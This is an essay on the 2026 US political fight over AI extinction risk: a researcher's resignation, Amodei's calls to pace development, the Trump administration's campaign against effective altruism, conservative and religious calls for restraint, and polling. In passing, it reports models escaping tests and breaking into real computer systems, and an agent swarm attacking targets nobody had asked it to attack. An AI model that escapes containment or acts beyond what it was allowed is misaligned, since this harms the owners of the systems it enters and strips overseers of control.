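In one week of September 2026, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic started a public argument about human extinction, and the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. Many voters shared the fear of extinction, so officials who opposed new rules had to address it. They did so largely by attacking effective altruism, which few of those voters knew much about.

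### The resignation and the call to slow down

On Tuesday 8 September, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but that summer OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had escaped from tests and broken into real computer systems, so Coxon's readers had a recent example to think about.

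The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that he gave Anthropic credit for its efforts but admitted that it still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of extinction. It reported that Hubinger's support made Coxon's warning far more explosive. Hubinger could not be dismissed as a disgruntled former employee because he still worked for the company.

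In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that weekend, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and he feared that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

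Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei didn't ask anyone to stop training models. He thought the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had requested in 2023 made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

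Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, also called for a slower pace. Karpf, who has no connection with the tech right, agreed that an unrestrained race was the worst way to develop AI, but he objected to letting Amodei set the pace because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

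One sentence in Amodei's essay supports that suspicion. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every leading company slows down equally, the one in front keeps its lead. That is a good reason for someone other than Amodei to write the rules, as Karpf wanted, but it doesn't affect how likely the swarm Amodei described is.

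### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The administration responded on Monday 14 September. Sacks, by then an outside adviser, asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). He also told CBS News that developers were responsible for making their technology safe.

Sacks had a point, because no law stops a company that fears its own product from developing it more slowly. But a company that slows down alone falls behind less careful rivals, and companies that agree to slow down together may violate antitrust law. Amodei had written that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

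Trump went much further than Sacks. That Monday he told Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax." On social media he compared the fear of AI to "Russiagate", his name for the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links with Russia, and to his own impeachments. Scribner (2026) reported both remarks that Tuesday in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*.

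A hoax requires somebody who knows the story is false. Coxon gave up a valuable job to tell this story, and Hubinger told it about his own employer shortly before a share sale, so they are unlikely to be lying, though they could be wrong. Trump's remark doesn't strictly contradict his earlier restrictions on Anthropic's models. Officials had justified the restrictions by the danger of people misusing AI, while Trump was denying that AI would act on its own.

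The Defense Department had also joined in by then. It posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X from the account of its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and added that the United States would remain "AI DOMINANT". Michael had negotiated with Anthropic before the department blacklisted it. He told Fox News that a "deep-rooted ideology", which he called "pretty dystopian", lay behind the calls for AI safety. Sacks repeated the charge he had been making since November 2025 about a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and said the rules its members wanted would handicap America against other countries.

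On 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the posts as the administration's own campaign, with effective altruists as the enemy. Several officials had settled on the same target within about two days.

Some accounts of the campaign include words that Pete Hegseth wrote much earlier. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his phrase "sanctimonious rhetoric" next to the September posts without giving its date. The phrase comes from his 27 February statement against Anthropic, which the EA Forum post *Department of War* reproduces. He was angry about a contract, and Coxon did not resign until more than six months later.

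### How the message spread

Conservative writers took up the theme within days. In *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, published on the website HotAir, Strom (2026) argued that the AI safety groups were "a clan" of friends with the same money and beliefs. He quoted a post pointing out that Bankman-Fried had led a $580 million investment in Anthropic in 2022. The post came from Innovation Council, the campaign group whose directors include two executives at Sacks's firm.

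Bankman-Fried did invest in Anthropic, and his investment was most of the money the company had raised by then. But he wasn't its first backer. Tallinn had led an earlier round in 2021, and FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold its Anthropic shares in 2024. Strom also accepted that some of the public's fear was "certainly organic".

Some of the online hostility was probably paid for. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported in November that companies or groups had likely paid more than 80 influencers on X over more than a year to promote articles favourable to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". One post was openly an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz. Other campaigns had links to Innovation Council Action. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project,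 a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies, and it inferred most of the payments from patterns in the posts. Its findings don't establish that anyone paid for the administration's memes.

On the weekend of 19 September, Trump announced an "AI Force", modelled on the Space Force of his first term, and invited "High I.Q." people to apply to run it. The announcement surprised his own advisers, according to *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (Curi, 2026). Trump blamed "Radical Left Democrats" for attacking AI. He said the new force would "cherish" the technology and deal with its harms through existing criminal law, much as Andreessen had proposed in 2023. Two of the likely candidates Curi lists, Scott Kupor and Sriram Krishnan, had worked for Andreessen's firm. A third, Chamath Palihapitiya, hosts a podcast with Sacks.

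### The memo

The campaign's best-known document is a memo that Axios first reported on 24 September, in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). Curi and Caputo obtained the memo and wrote that its author was a political adviser to Trump who didn't work at the White House, but that it had begun circulating there that week. Although people often attribute the memo to the White House, it is good evidence of what Trump's allies wanted him to believe, not a statement of government policy.

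The memo says effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". It says the movement also ranks people who don't yet exist above the living, and possible machine minds above Americans. The memo covers abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", and mentions Bankman-Fried. It doesn't directly connect Amodei to any of these, but under the heading "The Anthropic knot" it lists him and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network.

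The Amodeis do have ties to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, and Scribner mentions that Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Both Amodeis say they are not effective altruists, and Anthropic has tried to distance itself from the movement. The movement also has ties to Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, which received $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017.

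According to Curi and Caputo, the memo's author wrote it with Trump in mind, which suggests a purpose besides winning over the public. Some officials had been willing to work with Anthropic again since the spring, and a memo that made Amodei seem strange to Trump would make reconciliation harder. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting because, as one told Axios, "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

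### Why a small movement made a useful target

Most Americans were worried about AI, so mocking that worry weeks before an election was risky. Forlini thinks opponents of regulation attacked effective altruism to discredit a much broader anxiety before it could lead to legislation. The movement was a convenient target. In a 2024 survey on the EA Forum, 70 per cent of respondents leaned left, three-quarters were white, more than two-thirds were male, and their average age was 32. Some effective altruists have argued for open borders, others study whether shrimp can suffer, and the movement's most famous donor is in prison for fraud.

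Naming effective altruism was also a convenient way to single out Amodei. By mid-September the people asking for a slower pace included Musk, who had helped to elect Trump, and Altman, whom two directors with ties to effective altruism had helped to fire in 2023. Neither man is an effective altruist. Attacking effective altruism let officials avoid attacking Musk and treat the call for a slowdown as the project of one unpopular group, centred on a company they already disliked.

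The label was also useful against conservatives. In May, more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including Bannon, had signed a letter from the group Humans First asking him to require approval of the most powerful AI models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that effective altruists had a role in the group's origins, and that some Trump allies therefore suspected it was a front for rich donors.

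The officials may still have been sincere. Sacks had been blaming effective altruists for ten months, and Michael had spent much of the year fighting a company full of people he considered ideologues. Dislike of the movement also extends beyond Trump's supporters. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and that their claims about AI safety were "bullshit".

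The line about foreigners and shrimp also reflects a real disagreement. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism*, an essay that appeared two months before the campaign, argues that a parent rightly loves a daughter's smile more than a stranger's, and that effective altruists treat this preference as a defect. Vance had made a related argument in January 2025, saying that people should care for their family first, then their neighbours and fellow citizens, and only then the rest of the world. Someone who believes this has a principled reason to dislike a movement that sends most of its charity abroad. Compact also argues that the movement should be taken seriously despite its small size, because six grantmakers close to it gave away $1.25 billion in 2025.

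But the disagreement is about charity and has little to do with AI. A catastrophe of the kind Amodei described would hurt Americans along with everyone else, so a person who cared only about his own children would still want to know how likely it was. The memo's author had to bring up shrimp because the case for preventing human extinction doesn't depend on any unusual moral belief.

The campaign doesn't seem to have calmed the public. Forlini observed on 23 September that hostility to AI had apparently grown since the campaign began. She asked whether the administration was giving effective altruism its biggest platform yet.

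### Singer's reply

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired the movement's founders, replied on 20 October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026). He repeated his 1972 argument. Anyone who saw a child drowning in a shallow pond would jump in, even if it ruined their shoes. He thinks people in rich countries are walking past such ponds all the time, because they can save a child's life for a modest sum by paying for things like malaria nets.

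Singer wrote that donors following the advice of the charity evaluator GiveWell had given $1.4 billion to programmes expected to save more than 340,000 lives. He contrasted this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid, which, according to research he cites, have probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. He also argued that effective altruists had warned a decade earlier that AI systems might not do what people wanted, and that the summer's hacks had proved them right. He added that he was not a doomer and believed AI could go well.

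His point about the hacks is the strongest because it concerns a prediction that somebody could have checked. It supports the claim that AI systems will sometimes disobey, but only partly supports the claim that they will kill everyone. The lives saved are a good answer to anyone who calls the movement wicked, but being right about malaria nets is not evidence that the movement is right about AI.

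Singer was less fair in claiming that the critics attack the movement because they don't understand it. The memo's author gave a hostile caricature, but "foreigners over citizens" distorts a view Singer does hold, that distance and nationality don't reduce a person's claim to help. "Shrimp over families" is much further from the truth, since effective altruists typically give a tenth of their income and keep the rest for themselves and their families. Vasant Dhar, a reader who commented on the essay, worried instead that technology executives confuse most people by alternating between promising utopia and warning of disaster.

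### From a "hoax" to "joint guardrails"

By the time Singer replied, Trump had renamed his AI Force and given it a more serious leader. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members. None of the investors on Curi's list got the job. Trump's language stayed hostile, and he aimed it at a wider group. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics*, criticised Trump from the right, arguing that technological ambitions don't override constitutional rights. Later that month Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that Washington was losing patience with the AI companies' leaders and saw them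 as a serious political liability.

At the end of November, Amodei tried again with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined a law based on five principles. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and would pace the most advanced work in general. He again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

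This time he had an answer to Sacks's question about permission, because Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay probably achieved very little by itself. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, roughly what one would expect when only one company slows down.

Axios reported on 2 December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", the same term he had used for Anthropic's policies a year earlier. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative National Review, that the proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. Conservatives weren't the only ones who were suspicious. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted Axios on how unusual it was for companies to beg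 for limits, then suggested that perhaps they just wanted to keep out new competitors.

Trump never withdrew the word "hoax", but his administration acted as though AI posed some unusual dangers and took up part of the safety programme it was mocking. In September, the same month as the memes, he received China's president, Xi Jinping, on a state visit, and the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded this in a footnote. He also credited the administration with a White House Accord on Super Intelligence that recommended something close to his embedded evaluators for the whole industry.

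The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account was that both countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that Bessent claimed the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision made with AI. No written statement after the talks included that promise. It would be notable because the US government had punished Anthropic in February partly for refusing to let its models be used to choose whom to kill.

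A hotline would be useful even to someone who finds a robot takeover absurd, since one country could mistake a runaway AI agent from the other for a deliberate attack. The guardrails would matter more than the hotline if they ever took a definite form. Officials had argued all year that slowing down would hand the lead to China, but that objection is much weaker against limits that bind both countries. Trump has therefore moved some way towards the third of Amodei's September steps, which concerns foreign governments. His advisers still held the same position in December that Sacks had taken in September on binding rules for American companies.

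## Who on the right wants AI restrained?

On 15 September 2026, the day after Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, his former strategist Steve Bannon told a conference in Washington that AI was dangerous. He spoke straight after Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, who had said AI could escape human control "with potentially catastrophic consequences". *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reported that Bannon praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk".

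Many other Trump supporters want AI restrained. In 2025 more than half of the country's Republican governors opposed the tech right's attempt to stop state AI laws. By September 2026 slightly more of Trump's voters wanted to pause AI development than to continue it. These supporters have various reasons, and only some expect people to lose control of AI.

### The populists

Bannon objects above all to the people who own AI. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that he told the conference Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". He accused AI companies' chief executives of wanting the public to bear the risks and pay for any bailouts while they keep the profits. He also worries about work, and when Amodei predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, Bannon agreed that it would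 destroy the jobs where people in their twenties start their careers.

Sanders wants Congress to act, but Bannon would prefer an executive order from Trump because he thinks legislation will take too long. In a 2025 Fox News poll, only 11 per cent of voters thought the president should oversee AI. The secret letter that officials sent Anthropic in June 2026 is another reason to be wary of government by order.

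Joe Allen, who covers technology for Bannon's programme *War Room*, has a more religious objection. In his 2023 book *Dark Aeon* he attacked transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome the limits of the human body, as a rival to Christianity that puts a superintelligent machine in God's place. Allen takes the risk of extinction seriously, but he would presumably also oppose a machine that did exactly what its makers wanted, if they wanted it to merge with people and help them live for ever. He therefore fears much of what Yudkowsky, who began as a transhumanist, hoped would happen if AI safety researchers succeeded.

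Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has done the most to turn such worries into bills. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill requiring the Energy Department to test advanced AI systems before companies could release them. The tests would cover the risk of people losing control of a system, and a company that refused them would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill closely resembles one an AI safety group might have written, and it was stricter than SB 1047, under which developers would mostly have assessed their own models.

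Hawley's other proposals are further from AI safety. He held a hearing at which parents described how chatbots had encouraged their children to kill themselves, and then proposed a ban on AI companions for minors. He also wants companies to report how many workers they replace with AI. In a speech to the National Conservatism Conference, a gathering of the nationalist right, he said that only humans should drive cars and trucks, whereas few AI safety researchers object to driverless trucks as long as people can stop them.

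### Republican states

Republican governors and attorneys general fought preemption mostly to protect laws they had passed or wanted to pass. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and once Trump's press secretary, organised a letter from 17 Republican governors in June 2025, days before the Senate dropped its proposed ban on state AI laws. The governors argued that states needed to be able to protect their residents. Tennessee, for example, had a law against using AI to copy musicians' voices without permission. In May, 40 attorneys general from both parties had made a similar case to Congress, with scams and fake explicit images among their concerns.

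When Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI rules, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called this a subsidy to large technology companies. He said it would stop states from acting against apps that prey on children, data centres that use too much power and water, and online censorship of political speech. Andreessen had argued the opposite about censorship, warning that AI rules would lead to it.

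Catastrophic risk played little part in this. The main exception was in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who used to work at Google, proposed a bill requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for public safety and for protecting children. Its requirements were close to those of California's SB 53. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's legislators that it opposed the bill and considered it unfixable. So the administration also objected to safety laws proposed by Republicans, at least at the state level.

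### Evangelicals and Pope Leo

Some religious conservatives share the central worry of AI safety advocates. In May 2025 two evangelical pastors who have advised Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote him an open letter. They wanted America to develop AI quickly where it could cure diseases or solve practical problems, but not to build autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. Yudkowsky also opposes building such machines.

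Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that AI was now bringing another. A year later, he devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, to AI. In *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), he wrote that technology is not "inherently evil" but is "never neutral", because it takes on the character of the people who design, pay for, regulate and use it.

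In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV called for the world to "disarm" AI. Salesian Bulletin's *Pope Leo XIV's Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) explains that he wanted to free AI from domination, monopoly, manipulation and war, not to reject innovation. He also worried about inequality and about people losing their capacity for friendship and critical thought, according to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, an article on the American bishops' website (USCCB). He asked governments and companies to slow down, and he presented the encyclical beside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. When the argument about a slowdown began that September, Wysocki (2026) pointed out in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* that Leo had been talking about a pause long before.

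Leo and AI safety researchers agree about slowing down, but they start from different questions. Researchers usually ask whether an AI will do what people intend. Leo also asks whether people intend anything good. Suppose a company built an AI that obeyed it perfectly and used it to take over most of the economy. The technical problem of alignment would be solved, and Leo would still consider the result an evil. (Many AI safety researchers would be appalled too, but the technical work alone can't prevent it.)

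Leo doesn't belong to the American right, and his views on inequality are closer to Sanders's than to most Republicans'. He matters to the right because Trump won most Catholic voters in 2024 and Vance, a Catholic, has said he hopes for the pope's guidance on AI. It is also hard to tell conservative Catholics that slowing AI development is an effective altruist idea when the pope has asked for it.

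### Elon Musk

Musk fits neither side of the quarrel well. He gave more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024, by far the most of any donor on the tech right. He has also been afraid of AI for longer than most people who work on it. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. That December he helped found OpenAI, partly because he didn't trust Google to develop AI safely. He left OpenAI's board in 2018.

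His behaviour since then is harder to reconcile with his warnings. In March 2023 he signed the institute's letter asking for a six-month pause. He had registered his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared. The pause would not have held xAI back, because it had no model yet, and would have given it time to catch up. His support for SB 1047 the next year is better evidence that he was sincere, because by then xAI was training very large models and the law would have applied to it as well as to OpenAI.

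Musk worked for Trump from January to May 2025, running the office that cut government spending and staff. Sacks and his colleagues were writing the administration's AI policy then, and Musk made no visible effort to put safety rules into it. That July his chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler on X. A day later xAI released a more powerful version without publishing a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company. At the launch Musk said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it happen.

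Musk could sincerely fear AI and still build it. Anthropic's founders do the same, because they think careful people should be at the front. Musk's theory is that an AI designed to seek the truth would find human beings interesting and so want to keep them. In 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 to 20 per cent and said the likely benefits outweighed that risk. He seems to roughly share AI safety researchers' view of the danger, but to be much more confident that he can deal with it and much more willing to accept the risk that remains.

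Musk gave up little by endorsing Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026, since the plan was for the leading companies to slow down together. But the endorsement put him in open disagreement with Trump and Sacks on the most important question in AI policy, and he can't have needed effective altruists to persuade him. Musk shows that a person can belong to the tech right and still believe that AI might kill everyone.

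### What Republican voters think

Politico published the most widely reported poll on the subject that month. Public First, a London polling company (not the American election network of the same name), asked 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September how much risk there was that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent said this was "almost certain", 20 per cent called the risk "significant" and 26 per cent called it moderate. In total, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk, with 60 per cent of Trump's 2024 voters and 70 per cent of Harris's saying so.

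The same people chose between pausing AI development, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing it for the benefits. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported that Harris voters preferred a pause by 58 per cent to 28, and Trump voters by only 44 per cent to 40. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points for the whole sample and larger for each group of voters, so Trump voters were about evenly split between Bannon's position and Sacks's.

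The 63 per cent needs some care because Public First asked within a week of Coxon's resignation, when extinction was in the news, and "moderate" could mean a chance of 1 per cent to one person and 30 per cent to another. Other pollsters got very different totals by asking different questions. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a survey of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27 per cent said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. These results don't contradict each other, because people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely.

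The gap between the parties also depends on the question. It nearly disappears when pollsters ask about worry or risk in general, as in Pew Research's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) and a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026). It was also small when an unnamed pollster asked likely voters about their priorities, in a poll reported in *Trump and AI* (2026), and when YouGov (2026) asked about the speed of progress. But it was large when the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about regulation, and when AP-NORC later asked about speed, in a poll covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

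| Poll | Date and people asked | Answer | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research | June 2025, US adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 51% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026, 1,330 adult citizens | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 53% | 77% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June 2026, US adults | AI is advancing too quickly | 66% | 71% |
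| University of Wisconsin–Madison | Published July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 84% | 85% |
| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Safety is a higher priority than innovation | 73% | 80% |
| AP-NORC, in Fortune | Published October 2026, US adults | AI is developing "too fast" | About half | About three-quarters |

Republicans worry about AI nearly as much as Democrats do but are less sure that the government should act. One reason may be that they trust business more. Gallup (2026) found that only 27 per cent of Americans had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, and that Republicans were the most trusting group.

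Opinion on AI shows signs of becoming more partisan. Two-thirds of Republicans told YouGov around the start of June that AI was moving too quickly, but only about half said so in an AP-NORC poll published in October. In between, Trump had called the fear of AI a hoax, though his remarks may not explain the drop because the two organisations use different samples. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives better evidence because it compares answers over time. The share of liberals who worried about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent three years later, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

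Bannon also can't claim to speak for Trump's most loyal voters on AI. Fox News (2026) polled 1,001 registered voters from 17 to 20 April and found that 53 per cent of Republicans viewed AI favourably, as did 57 per cent of those who identified with Trump's movement. Republicans didn't simply follow Trump either. In *Trump and AI*, 77 per cent of them approved of his work as president, but only 40 per cent approved of his AI policy. Another 42 per cent weren't sure about the policy, which suggests that many hadn't thought about it much. In the survey Jain described, just 6 per cent of voters put AI among their two most important issues.

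### An alliance with different aims

The Future of Life Institute has done the most to bring populists and AI safety advocates together. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and so did Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Paolo Benanti, the Vatican adviser who later called Thiel's ideas a heresy. The institute followed this with a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" about protecting human agency, preventing concentrations of power and holding companies responsible. It also organised the September conference where Bannon and Sanders spoke.

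Some people belong to both camps. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist with longstanding ties to effective altruism, spoke at the same National Conservatism Conference as Hawley and urged the audience to oppose superintelligence. He argued that AI industry leaders have very little in common with people who care about faith, family and nation.

The allies disagree most about China. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants. Curi quotes Bannon's demand to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party, and Bannon would cut off all chips and American technology. Many AI safety advocates agree with him about chips, because a China with less computing power is less able to race. But a treaty would require the two governments to inspect each other's data centres,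 and Bannon has shown no interest in such cooperation.

Populists have reason to distrust the politics and rich donors of the people they are working with. Some of Trump's allies already suspected that Humans First was a front, and Sacks could call the September conference a front too, because Buterin's gift made its organiser rich.

AI safety supporters have their own reasons to hesitate. Bannon went to prison in 2024 for defying a congressional subpoena about the attack on the Capitol, and he still maintains that Trump won the 2020 election. Working with him gives him some respectability and could drive away Democrats, who have so far supplied more votes for AI safety laws. A broad alliance may also lose its focus. Speakers at the conference discussed chatbots and suicide, bias against women and automated weapons as well as superintelligence. Laws on chatbots and suicide or on bias would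 do little to stop people from losing control of an advanced AI. On the other hand, an AI safety movement with only Democratic allies would have been very weak since January 2025, and Republican governors and senators did much of the work of saving state AI laws.

If researchers solved the control problem tomorrow, it would be easier to tell who shares AI safety's beliefs and who shares only its demands. Many AI safety researchers would then want to build superintelligence, some of them eagerly, because they expect it to cure diseases and end poverty. Allen and Hawley would still oppose it. DeSantis would still want to protect children and limit data centres, and Leo would still ask who owned the machines. By this test, Moore and Rodriguez are the closest to AI safety, because they object specifically to machines nobody can control. Bannon is somewhere in between, because he talks about the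 "bottomless pit abyss of the downside" but also objects to oligarchs, whom a safe superintelligence would make even richer.

The public is divided in a similar way. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about AI agents doing it on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that people worried more about misuse than about AI acting by itself, and that most wanted to slow development but not stop it. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, took a similar position in September, saying that Congress would "potentially" need to set limits but ruling out a moratorium because "we will lose the race".

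These differences matter little while everyone in the alliance is trying to block the same bill, but they would become important if Congress offered strict federal tests for the most powerful models in exchange for overriding other state AI laws. An AI safety group that cares mainly about extinction might reasonably accept that trade. Hawley might be tempted, since he proposed such tests himself. The governors would have strong reason to refuse because they would lose most of what they fought for in 2025.

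## How do people who see one movement explain the split?

Trump's allies were attacking effective altruism in September 2026, and so was Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to study existential risk and has no sympathy for Trump's side either. Four days after Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, Torres (2026) called the movement "a dangerous cult" and Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have argued since 2023 that the people who fear advanced AI and the people who want it sooner belong to a single movement.

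People who hold this view accept that the two sides are enemies, but say both want the same machine and the same future. Torres wrote in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that the two visions are "more or less identical". Fear of AI has also helped to create AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. *Whose Safety?* (Ahmed et al., 2026) concludes that the threat of apocalypse hasn't stopped these people from building AI, but "animates their quest to develop it first". On this view, a citizen who doesn't want a superintelligence at all has neither side to support, and the quarrel distracts from present harms. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, recommends an article by the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who thinks a fairer debate would pay more attention to whom AI systems exclude.

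Writers who describe "one movement" may mean that the two sides have the same origins, hold the same beliefs, depend on the same people or have the same political effect. Some put neoreaction at the centre of the movement, while others make their case without it.

### Seven ideologies

Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on modern eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* In April 2024 they published the full argument in First Monday, an online journal. They argued that companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, because of seven ideologies whose initials form the acronym. The dates and people below come from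 Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which explains the paper for general readers.

| Ideology | Beginnings | Central belief | Leading figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Word 1957, movement late 1980s | People should use technology to become more than human | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | 1988 | Technology and free markets can expand life and intelligence without limit | Max More |
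| Singularitarianism | 1991 | Self-improving AI will bring a sudden break in history | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | 2010 | Our descendants, many of them digital, should spread through the universe and redesign it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | 2009 | People can learn to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about | Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander |
| Effective altruism | 2011 | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
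| Longtermism | Late 2010s | The far future matters more than nearly anything happening today | Bostrom, MacAskill, Hilary Greaves |

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, finds four reasons in the paper for treating the seven as a bundle. They share a history and many members, they expect either paradise or doom, discriminatory attitudes are common among them, and they have great influence in the technology industry.

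The ideologies share members. Globaia lists Bostrom under four of the seven and Yudkowsky under three. The same donors also funded AI safety and AI companies. Musk, Thiel, Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI when it began in 2015. Anthropic's early investors included some of AI safety's biggest donors.

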